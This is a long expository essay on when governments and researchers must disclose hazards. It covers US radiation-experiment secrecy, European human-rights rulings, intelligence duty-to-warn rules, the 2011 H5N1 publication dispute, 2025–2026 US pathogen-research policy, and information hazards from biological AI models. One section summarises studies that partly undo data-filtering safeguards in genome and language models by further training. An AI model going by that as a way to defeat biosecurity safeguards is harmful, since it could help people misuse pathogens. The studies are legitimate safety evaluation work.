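Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic bomb project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to measure how the body retains and excretes it. The data later helped protect plutonium workers, but nobody expected the injections to help the patients. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) inherited the reports when it took over the project in January 1947.

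ACHRE, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments that President Clinton created in 1994, reconstructed how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) handled them. Hymer Friedell, a senior doctor on the project, had recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because it revealed nothing that the declassification guide protected. In February an AEC declassification officer decided against release, writing that the report's cold tone would have a very poor effect on the public and that without proof of consent the government was open to "a devastating lawsuit".

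On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this reaction into a general instruction. The AEC was to release no document that referred to experiments on humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and staff were to classify such documents as secret. According to the transcription in Valtin (2012), *U.S. AEC document*, the instruction exempted clinical and therapeutic uses of radioisotopes, so staff could still publish favorable news about radiation in medicine.

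That July, the directors of two divisions at Argonne, an AEC laboratory, argued that releasing the plutonium reports would not harm the national interest. The AEC refused because the doctors had not given the plutonium as a treatment. Its general manager, Carroll Wilson, had meanwhile set conditions for future human experiments, including a reasonable hope of benefit to the patient and, by November, "informed consent in writing". The AEC also used these conditions to decide which old experiments it could declassify, and it kept those that did not meet them secret.

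Insurance and public relations officials reviewed medical reports before declassification until at least April 1949, according to notes in ACHRE's report. One insurance official considered whether a paper might arouse "claim consciousness" among former employees. A medical adviser proposed that a document count as unclassified only if, among other things, it would not cause "mass hysteria".

Workers and neighbours were in the same position as the patients. The Harvard Crimson (1989) reported that by October 1948 AEC advisers knew enough about plutonium particles escaping from the Hanford plant in Washington state to worry about workers' health, but decided not to recommend closing the plant while engineers stopped the release. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the government did not disclose the full details of 250 intentional releases of radiation near Pueblo lands in New Mexico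 until 1994. When the internal papers came out, Deseret News (1994) noted that officials had claimed for decades that such secrecy served only national security.

### What the Advisory Committee concluded in 1995

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) concluded that officials had kept information secret to avoid embarrassment and legal liability, while telling the public that national security was the only reason. Some of the rules for deciding what to keep secret were themselves secret. Officials also feared that people would misunderstand the information and overreact, or understand it and stop supporting the weapons programme. Some secrecy involved deception, as when researchers used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants for studies of fallout.

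The committee did not find that all the secrecy was unjustified, and it found very few cases after about 1950 in which the government had classified the existence of a human radiation study. It also acknowledged in a note that some officials may have sincerely equated bad publicity with danger to the nation. If they did, their motives were better, but their example also shows how easily officials can stretch a national security rule to cover embarrassment. President Truman limited classification to national security in 1951, but officials kept withholding embarrassing material informally. Executive Order 13526 bans classifying information to avoid embarrassment, but the ban does little to stop an official from leaving it unpublished.

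The committee recommended that the government give a personal apology and money to the plutonium patients and to a few others whose treatment officials had concealed to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. If they had died, the money would go to their families. The committee recommended this even where nobody could show physical injury, because secrecy had taken away their chance to seek redress. It recommended only an apology for people whom researchers had used without consent but had neither injured nor deceived in this way.

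Telling former subjects now, so that they could protect their health, was a separate matter, and here the committee set a numerical test. The government should notify a person only if both of these held:

- the experiment had added at least 1 in 1,000 to the person's remaining lifetime risk of fatal cancer, and raised the risk for the organ concerned by more than 10%;
- early detection and treatment would do more good than harm.

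The committee admitted that it had chosen the first figure arbitrarily. For comparison, about 220 in 1,000 Americans died of cancer anyway. The committee counted anxiety, false test results, stigma and trouble with insurers among the possible harms of notifying people. From its records of about 4,000 experiments, it examined the types most likely to meet the criteria for notification and found no subjects who needed to be notified for the sake of their health.

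Clinton accepted the moral criticism in October 1995. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying that officials had hidden the experiments out of "the simple fear of embarrassment" and that this "was wrong".

### The European Court of Human Rights

The British servicemen Kenneth McGinley and Edward Egan took a similar complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Between 1952 and 1967, Britain tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific and Australia with more than 20,000 servicemen present. At Christmas Island in 1958, officers ordered men to line up in the open, facing away from the explosions with their eyes covered. McGinley was about 25 miles from five of the explosions, and Egan was on a ship about 60 miles from one.

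McGinley later had several illnesses, which he blamed on radiation, and asked for a larger pension. The Ministry of Defence replied that his exposure was "ZERO". Nobody had measured it, since only about 1,000 people working in controlled areas had worn film badges. The government explained that badges at earlier tests had shown no measurable exposure among men with duties like his. A dermatologist advised the pensions department to consult a radiation expert, but the department declined because the ministry had already said there was no exposure. Measurements of radiation around the island were in an archive closed to the public.

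In *McGinley and Egan v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state engaging in hazardous activities that might have hidden effects on the health of those involved must give them an effective and accessible procedure for seeking relevant information. The court based this duty on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. But it ruled for Britain by five votes to four, because McGinley and Egan had not used a pensions tribunal rule that would have let them apply for documents. One dissenting judge, Pekkanen, objected that the rule was available for only six weeks and that nobody had shown that any other route existed.

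Under this test the state must answer people who ask, which is little help to people who suspect nothing. The court had gone further a few months earlier in *Guerra v. Italy*, where it found a breach because the authorities had not given people living near a chemical factory the information they needed to assess the danger.

*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a municipal rubbish tip above a slum in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts reported to a local court that nothing at the tip prevented a methane explosion, but the authorities did not act on the report. In April 1993 the methane exploded, and the refuse buried houses and killed 39 people, nine of them from Maşallah Öneryıldız's family. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 2, the right to life, because the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the people below and had neither removed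 the danger nor told them about it. Residents had built there illegally, but that did not excuse the failure to inform them. The court added that a warning alone would not have been enough, because the city could have installed a system to vent the gas.

In *Roche v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights (2005) heard the case of Thomas Roche, who had taken part in military tests of mustard gas and nerve gas at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, and had spent years trying to find out what he had been given. Officials released documents piecemeal. The judges unanimously found a breach of Article 8, because a person who persistently asks for such information should not have to start a lawsuit to get it. That weakened the reasoning that had defeated McGinley, who could have obtained papers only through his pension appeal. Roche still could not sue over the tests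 themselves, because the court accepted, by nine votes to eight, the British law that protected the Crown from his claim.

None of these judgments required a state to reveal a secret it still needed for its defence. In McGinley's case, the government itself maintained that the radiation measurements raised no security concerns. The Strasbourg cases therefore establish that a state may not leave exposed people ignorant out of neglect or habit, but not whether a court would require a warning that also revealed how a weapon works.

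### Why American failure-to-warn claims failed

The United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and fallout drifted over towns in Utah, Nevada and Arizona. Nearly 1,200 people sued in *Allen v. United States*. They argued that the AEC had failed to measure the fallout properly and to tell residents about simple precautions, such as staying indoors and washing off the dust. In 1984, Judge Bruce Jenkins of the federal court in Utah found the government negligent and ruled for some of the plaintiffs whose cases he tried first.

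An appeals court reversed him in 1987 without deciding that the AEC had behaved well. Americans can sue their government for negligence only because the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows it, and the act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", meaning a choice the law leaves to officials' judgment, even if they abuse that discretion. No statute or regulation specified exactly what warnings the AEC had to give, so the judges treated its choices about safety and public information as discretionary. One of them, Monroe McKay, agreed with the result but said the old rule that the king can do no wrong had largely survived the American Revolution.

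Veterans of the tests lost in another appeals court the same year. An older doctrine barred them from suing over injuries received in service, so they argued that the government had committed a separate wrong by failing to warn them after they left the forces. The judges held that whether to warn them was also a discretionary decision, since officials had to weigh the evidence of risk, the cost of finding people and the effects of warning them.

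*Begay v. United States* (1985) may be the most troubling of these cases, because the people who kept silent were public health researchers. The US Public Health Service needed mine owners' permission to enter the mines and study uranium miners, many of them Navajo, so it agreed not to alarm the miners about radiation. The researchers could argue that without access nobody would have learned how dangerous the mines were, and their findings did eventually support safety limits. But miners kept breathing radon during the study. The court again found that the decision not to warn them was discretionary.

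Congress provided a political remedy through the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which apologised and offered $50,000 to people downwind of the tests who had developed listed diseases, and $100,000 to uranium miners. In court, a broad government responsibility for public safety gives an American citizen very little to enforce. But in 1988 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Berkovitz v. United States* that the exclusion for discretionary decisions does not apply when officials ignore a specific, mandatory instruction. A duty to warn is therefore much stronger against the government if a rule states who must warn whom, and when.

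State courts have imposed duties to warn on professionals, within limits. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his psychologist that he meant to kill a particular young woman, and nobody warned her before he did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaching confidentiality. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court refused to extend the duty. A county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The judges doubted that a general warning to local parents would have achieved much. The result was harsh for the child's parents, who might well have kept him at home if warned, but the decision remains one of the clearest legal statements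 that a duty to warn requires an identifiable person to warn.

### Directive 191 and the Khashoggi case

In July 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, formalised US intelligence agencies' duty to warn as Intelligence Community Directive 191. The duty had existed in principle for decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). Under the directive, ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, an agency that acquires "credible and specific" information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and it includes threats against a building, business or other location.

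An employee who finds such information must report it to the agency immediately. A senior officer then checks that it is credible and specific enough for a useful warning, and a different senior officer decides whether to waive the duty. If it is unclear whether the information meets the threshold, and there is no ground for a waiver, the agency should warn. Where possible, it prepares an unclassified version that leaves out sources and methods, and it may deliver the warning anonymously if that is the only way to protect those sources and methods. It must keep records of warnings and of decisions not to warn.

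The agency may waive the duty for several reasons:

- the victim already knows of the threat;
- the victim is in danger only because of taking part in an armed conflict;
- the agency reasonably believes that the victim is a terrorist, drug trafficker, assassin or violent criminal;
- a warning would unduly endanger US personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information;
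- there is no reasonable way to deliver the warning.

The exception for sources and methods is the widest, because almost any intelligence warning reveals something about how the agency learned of the plot. The directive also gives victims and their families no right they can enforce in court.

The duty-to-warn directive does not cover accidents, pollution or dangerous technology in general. Soon after it was published, emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks* (2015) asked how it would apply to cyberattacks. Under the directive's definitions, a plan to shut down the ventilators in a particular hospital would probably qualify, while a plan to steal its patient records would not.

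The main litigation concerned Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist living in the United States. Saudi agents murdered him in their country's Istanbul consulate in October 2018. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists asked four intelligence agencies for any records about a duty to warn him. The agencies refused to confirm or deny that they had any. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA once gave the same answer about.

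In *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2021), Judge Katsas, writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the agencies' refusal to say whether they had records. If the agencies confirmed that records existed, the plotters could infer that someone had been watching them, and if they denied it, adversaries would learn of a blind spot. The agencies also could not answer only in harmless cases, because their silence in the others would then reveal the answer. A State Department spokesman had publicly said that the United States had no advance knowledge of Khashoggi's disappearance, but the court held that one department's statement does not bind another. It required only that the agencies' fears be "logical or plausible".

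Human Rights Watch (2020) had argued in a brief that such an answer would make it impossible for the courts and the public to know whether the government was fulfilling its duty. That seems right about the public. The judges' reasoning about sources is also hard to fault, and it would apply to almost every request of this kind. As a result, only the government can check whether it is fulfilling the duty, so the duty depends on inspectors and legislators with access to the records.

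### The Tshwane Principles

Two years before the directive, human rights lawyers had proposed more general limits on government secrecy. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, came from 22 organisations that consulted more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. The principles draw on international and national law but do not bind governments.

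Under Principle 3, a government may withhold information for national security only if disclosure poses "a real and identifiable risk of significant harm" to a legitimate security interest, the harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and no less restrictive measure would prevent it. Officials may not consider their own embarrassment. Principle 9 accepts secrecy about weapons, intelligence methods, and critical-infrastructure protections that depend on secrecy to work.

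Principle 10 lists information that should presumptively be public. When there is an imminent or actual threat to public health, safety or the environment, this includes everything that could help people understand the threat or reduce the harm, whether the threat comes from nature, the state or a private company. The presumption is strong but, unlike the one for gross violations of human rights, not absolute. A government can withhold such information only in the most exceptional circumstances, for a strictly limited time, and if it has no reasonable way to limit the harm from disclosure.

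Other provisions address faults that ACHRE had found. Principle 12 gives the public access to the written standards for classification and a chance to comment on them before they take effect. Under Principle 1, a company may not cite national security to withhold information unless a responsible public authority has authorised or confirmed the claim. Principle 19 would allow an answer like the one in the Khashoggi case only where the law designates a category of information whose very existence needs protection.

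The principles are vaguest where a risk is uncertain. The word "imminent" describes a toxic cloud much better than a weakness that somebody may exploit next year, and the principles set no probability above which officials must disclose a risk.

### Consent, accountability and the case for silence

The simplest moral argument for telling people about a risk is that they cannot consent to it without knowing about it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) took this view, holding that researchers wrong people by using them without consent, even if no injury follows. The argument is strong for a hospital patient but harder to apply to a whole population, because requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block a power station or vaccine campaign. The physicists who judged whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere could not have asked everyone in the world for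 consent, but they could have told more elected leaders.

The philosopher Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1982) treats secrecy as morally neutral in itself, since people need some control over what others know about them. She argues that this need justifies less secrecy as the secret-keeper gains power over others. Officials who conceal a danger escape criticism that might correct their judgment, and they can easily mistake their own convenience for the public interest. The AEC's insurance reviewers fit this description well.

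Citizens cannot judge a policy they know nothing about, but some policies they would approve of work only in secret. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a secret is legitimate only if citizens and their representatives can debate whether to keep that kind of secret. Voters can, for example, approve of unmarked police cars without knowing which cars they are. Officials can also disclose the details later, when they no longer matter to the operation. The AEC's rule allowing officials to hide experiments to avoid lawsuits fails this test. It would not have survived public debate, which is presumably why it was secret.

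Rahul Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) raises the main objection to relying on public debate about secrecy rules. Such debate cannot show whether officials follow a rule in a particular case, because the facts of the case are secret. Judges and legislators who try to check often depend on the same officials for information. Disclosure after the event can come too late, as it did for most of the plutonium patients. Thompson's test is therefore more useful for ruling out bad reasons for secrecy than for detecting the misuse of good ones.

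Disclosure can also do harm. Officials have often feared that it would cause panic, but sociologists who study disasters, beginning with Enrico Quarantelli in the 1950s, have found that people seldom panic and more often underreact to warnings. Fear of panic therefore deserves suspicion as a reason for secrecy when officials give it without evidence. False alarms are a more serious objection, because even a warning that is reasonable on the evidence can leave people worse off. In 1976 the US government feared a deadly influenza epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign after reports of a paralysing illness among those vaccinated.

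A defender of disclosure can reply that an honest warning says how uncertain the danger is, and that people who later learn a danger was concealed trust the next reassurance less. Both replies have force, but neither deals with a warning that helps an attacker. Telling soldiers how much radiation they had received did not help an enemy build a bomb. But when the danger is a method that others could copy, a warning may reach people who would use it.

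### Conditions for a duty, and a diffuse risk

Four conditions recur in these cases, although no court or code has adopted them as a single test:

1. Somebody has credible knowledge of the danger. The experts' report on the Istanbul tip was enough, although nobody could say when the gas would explode.
2. The people exposed are identifiable, at least as a group. Residents below a tip qualify, and in California an unspecified child did not.
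3. They could do something useful with the warning, such as moving, seeing a doctor or washing off fallout.
4. No less harmful way of telling them would serve. If one exists, the duty is to use it, as an intelligence agency does when it removes sources and methods from a warning.

Suppose a laboratory discovers that an unreleased AI model can guide a person with little training through most of the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. The laboratory knows of nobody who plans to make one. The finding may be credible if the laboratory has repeated the test and someone independent has checked it, but how well success in a test predicts success in a real attack remains uncertain. Directive 191 would not apply, since there is no impending threat and no intended victim. The rubbish tip in Istanbul is a closer comparison, because the hazard there was known but its trigger was unpredictable.

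Exposure is the harder condition. Imagine that the laboratory puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 a year, and expects an attack to kill 100,000 people in a country of 300 million. (These numbers are invented.) The expected toll is

1/10,000 × 100,000 = 10 deaths a year

which is serious enough to justify considerable effort. But each resident's own risk is 10 in 300 million, or 1 in 30 million a year. Over 50 years it reaches about 1 in 600,000, some 600 times below the level at which ACHRE would have considered notifying a research subject. A threshold designed for individuals can therefore never be met by a risk spread this thinly, however many deaths it implies in total.

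Ordinary residents could also do little to protect themselves, but the developer could restrict the model, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and health officials could prepare. These three groups have the strongest claim to be told, in whatever detail each needs to act. As in Istanbul, the laboratory's duty to remove the hazard, here by changing the model, matters more than its duty to warn people.

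How much the public should be told depends on whether voting, protesting and demanding better rules count as useful responses to a warning. If only medical or physical self-protection counts, residents are owed almost nothing in this case. If political action also counts, they are owed at least the finding in general terms and the rule officials used to decide to withhold the rest. ACHRE's recommendations support the broader reading. The committee saw no medical reason to notify surviving subjects, yet it recommended paying the plutonium patients' families because secrecy had deprived those patients of the chance to complain.

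## Restricting dangerous biology, from the 2011 influenza papers to AI models

In 2011 two influenza laboratories had results that could alert health officials to a possible pandemic, but might also help someone start one.

### The influenza papers

H5N1 avian influenza was devastating bird populations. It seldom infected people, but more than half of those known to have caught it died, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It did not spread from person to person, and scientists wanted to know whether it could begin to. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main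 US funder of medical research, funded both projects.

*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. The field therefore knew that the experiment had worked before any official tried to keep the details secret.

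US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use research but had no legal power over publication, to review both manuscripts. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers without the information needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring did not justify the risk of misuse. Accidents in laboratories that copied the work were a secondary concern. The government agreed, and the journals held the papers back.

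Breit's committee and the NSA had both made similar requests before, so *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* goes too far in calling this one unprecedented in the history of science.

### Why nobody could run a restricted version

The board still wanted selected researchers and health officials to receive the full text. A laboratory that tracked bird viruses in Southeast Asia, for example, might use the details to recognise a dangerous strain early. But someone had to hold the text, decide who qualified and answer for mistakes. Ken Berns, a member of the board, explains in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

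Under US law, publishing the papers in full was simpler than sharing the details with a few hundred chosen readers. NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research, said the government was supposed to classify such work or leave it unrestricted. Classification would have shut out most of the foreign laboratories that needed the details, and it could not have bound Fouchier's colleagues in Rotterdam. An agency that kept an unclassified copy might have had to release it under the Freedom of Information Act. A paper sent only to chosen readers would not have counted as published, so sending it abroad might have required export licences.

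Foreign scientists also objected. In February 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Influenza researchers had already begun a 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, which eventually lasted about a year.

The US government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that on 30 March 2012 the board unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. NIH attributed the change to clearer manuscripts, advice from influenza experts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it.

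These reasons imply that the details had never been as dangerous as the board feared. Berns's explanation is less comfortable, because it suggests that the board might have preferred partial secrecy if anyone had been able to run it. Michael Osterholm, who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, complained to NIH that it had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce the result it got. (He directs CIDRAP, a research centre in Minnesota whose news service covered the dispute.)

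### The Dutch export licence

NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April, but Fouchier still could not publish. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was using export control law to stop him from sending the revised manuscript to *Science*. European rules required a licence to export certain technology that could contribute to weapons, and Dutch officials held that the rules covered the methods in the paper. Fouchier threatened to submit it without a licence, then applied for one under protest. The government granted the licence a week after NIH's announcement. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

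Erasmus Medical Center argued in court that it had never needed the licence. The European rules exempted "basic scientific research", but in 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that Fouchier's work had a practical aim and fell outside the exemption. An appeals court set the judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the work was exempt, because the centre already had its licence and no longer had a legal interest in a ruling.

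The American board's advice had attracted worldwide attention, but the journals were free to ignore it. The Dutch trade officials had the power to stop the paper, although their rules exempted information that was already public and gave little guidance on weighing a health warning against a risk of misuse.

### From the manuscript to the grant

By the time a journal receives a paper, the authors' colleagues, the reviewers and perhaps a conference audience know what is in it. Officials therefore turned their attention to whether an experiment should be funded in the first place. The NSABB had proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research in June 2007, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how the proposal received no official response until the influenza papers appeared.

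The government issued its first general policy on 29 March 2012, the day before the board announced its reversal. Funding agencies had to check their projects for seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy gave universities and other research institutions a similar duty. That October the White House stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a special review for enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. In 2024 the Biden administration merged these rules into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

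On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways, and ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy within 120 days. In its *Implementation Update* two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and withdrew its plans to implement the 2024 policy.

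The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". A single independent body reviews research that only might achieve such an outcome, and should normally advise the funding agency within 90 days. A scientist whose project unexpectedly meets the definition of banned research must stop and report it within 24 hours. A funding recipient that violates the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

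The policy counts an information hazard as a possible "negative societal consequence", so scientists must consider before an experiment whether the knowledge it produces could cause serious harm. A project's safety plan can require the authors to alert a journal before submitting a manuscript. Editors "could consider" a stricter review, but the policy does not require them to, so the government still has no general power to stop an unclassified paper.

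Refusing to fund an experiment avoids the problem the board could not solve in 2012, because there is no result to guard. But a refusal is harder to assess than a redaction, since readers of a redacted paper can see that something was withheld, while an experiment that never took place has no findings to cite or count. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive material. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must also report dangerous research funded by others, but the agencies treat those reports as proprietary, so the public usually does not learn of the work.

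In late 2026 the change was still incomplete. The policy gives agencies 120 days in one place and 180 in another to issue their guidance, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all previously flagged projects paused until NIH's own requirements were in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still described that pause as current and told institutions to watch for guidance. So in practice, the 2025 suspension was still stopping most of this research.

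### The scientists' objection

Supporters of the ban point out that nobody can take back a released pathogen or a published method. If an experiment has a small chance of contributing to a pandemic, its expected harm can exceed the benefit of one more paper, and the people who would bear that harm never agreed to it. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director defended the ban as protection for American lives.

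Many microbiologists reply that defenders lose the knowledge too. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which warned that the banned categories are so broad that stopping the work "will impede our ability as a nation" to address infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and it allows a reviewer to weigh medical benefits against the risks, with a 30-day review in an emergency. But a scientist often learns which experiments matter for a vaccine only after doing them.

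Vague wording can make the new policy deter more research than it prohibits. Older policies listed pathogens, whereas the new one covers experiments based on what they might cause. The drafters had a good reason to drop the list, since it can miss new dangers. But a scientist who could lose funding for five years may avoid a permitted experiment because its status is unclear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the wording would complicate the rules.

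An earlier case shows how withholding information can hurt defenders. In 2013 Californian health scientists announced a new type of botulinum toxin, which they believed existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They published the discovery but withheld the gene sequence until a treatment existed, so other laboratories could not readily check the claim. Government scientists later found that an antitoxin already in use neutralised the toxin. The Californian scientists had acted reasonably on what they knew, but withholding the sequence delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than they thought.

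### Training data that biological AI models never see

The 2026 policy covers dangerous organisms that scientists plan to make from computer-generated designs. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models that can design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a new body that will review AI's use in biology, but the policy text provides only for an interagency group to "monitor advancements".

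Some developers have restricted their own AI models by leaving data on viruses out of the training. A genome language model learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and it can predict the effects of a mutation or write new sequences. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released its genome model Evo 2 to the public in February 2025. It had excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. The developers found that the model did poorly on those viruses, as they had intended. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds protein models, had filtered viral and toxin data out of the open version of its ESM3 model.

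This is another form of redaction, but the developer removes information from a model while the same information stays in public databases. Anyone who downloads the model can try to train the missing material back in. In 2025, several groups tested how well the omission withstands such retraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others after software had removed documents about biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the models showed no loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given safeguards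 only after training. But when the researchers put the missing information into the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. The models were also small by 2025 standards, and the tests measured answers to questions rather than success in a laboratory.

Black and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result with Evo 2 itself, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They trained the model further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. As a control, they trained another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. The first copy became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. It could also identify, to some extent, the variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, though its extra training had included no sequences from that virus. It scored 0.6 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The extra training therefore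 partly reversed the omission, but the recovered skill was weak. Wei and colleagues (2025) tested similar models in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* and also recovered some excluded knowledge quickly. They found that some useful signals had survived the filtering.

Together, the experiments suggest that leaving data out makes misuse harder but does not prevent it, and that it helps more when the missing data are hard to find elsewhere. It certainly hinders defenders too, since a vaccine researcher who downloads Evo 2 also gets a model that performs poorly on human viruses.

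### Graded access to data

If people can use public data to undo a filter, the next step is to control some of the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes sorting biological data into levels modelled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data linking changes in a pathogen to dangerous traits such as easier spread, which approved researchers could analyse on secure computers. The proposal focuses on new data because nobody can withdraw sequences that thousands of people have already copied.

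Researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins could weaken the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. They told suppliers and officials privately, helped repair the software, and published the finding in *Science* in October 2025 (Wittmann and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). After the repair, the software caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to work. The sensitive data and code went to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which checks who is asking for them and why. IBBIS was willing to run much the same arrangement that the board's 2011 plan had needed.

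This arrangement resolves Berns's practical complaint, at least for one paper, but it may not work for a whole field. A small organisation can vet a few dozen requests, but thousands of laboratories may want access to influenza data, and those in poorer countries could wait longest or fail an identity check designed for large universities. Countries that supply virus samples may also share fewer if foreign gatekeepers decide who sees the results.

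Screening DNA orders avoids part of the conflict because it restricts physical material but leaves knowledge open. From 13 July 2027, NIH grantees must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, under guidance that NIH issued on 13 November 2026.

### Published ratings and secret questions

Developers of general AI models publish their judgment of the danger but withhold much of the test behind it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. That July, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological capability, also as a precaution. Both companies published summaries and scores, but not the full set of test questions.

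The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Its creators restrict access to the questions, partly because detailed answers could help someone misuse a virus, and partly because a model that had seen the questions in training would get a misleadingly high score.

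The second reason would justify keeping even a harmless test secret, but only while developers use the questions. Whichever reason applies, the public cannot judge whether a good score means that a model could help an amateur or only that it contains expert knowledge. Developers can reply that most people need only the rating, and that outside specialists can inspect the questions in confidence. Such a review works if the specialists are independent and free to publish their disagreement. A developer that chooses the test, keeps the questions secret and announces the rating asks for more trust than the influenza board did, because the board published its votes and reasons.

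## AI researchers choose what to withhold, 2011 to 2023

AI researchers began withholding results years before any government asked them to. Many were funded by companies, posted papers online before peer review, and released programs that anyone could download, whereas a biologist with a worrying manuscript answered to a funder, a journal and sometimes an advisory board. Until governments started testing models in 2023, private individuals and organizations made almost all the decisions about what to keep secret about AI risk, and philosophers and AI researchers supplied the arguments for secrecy.

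### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, listed more than thirty kinds of information hazard, from spoiled film endings to engineered viruses. Five of them matter most for AI:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In AI, the details could be a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which let anyone who has them run the model.
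- An idea hazard comes from a general idea. A capable developer may need to know only that a thing can be done.
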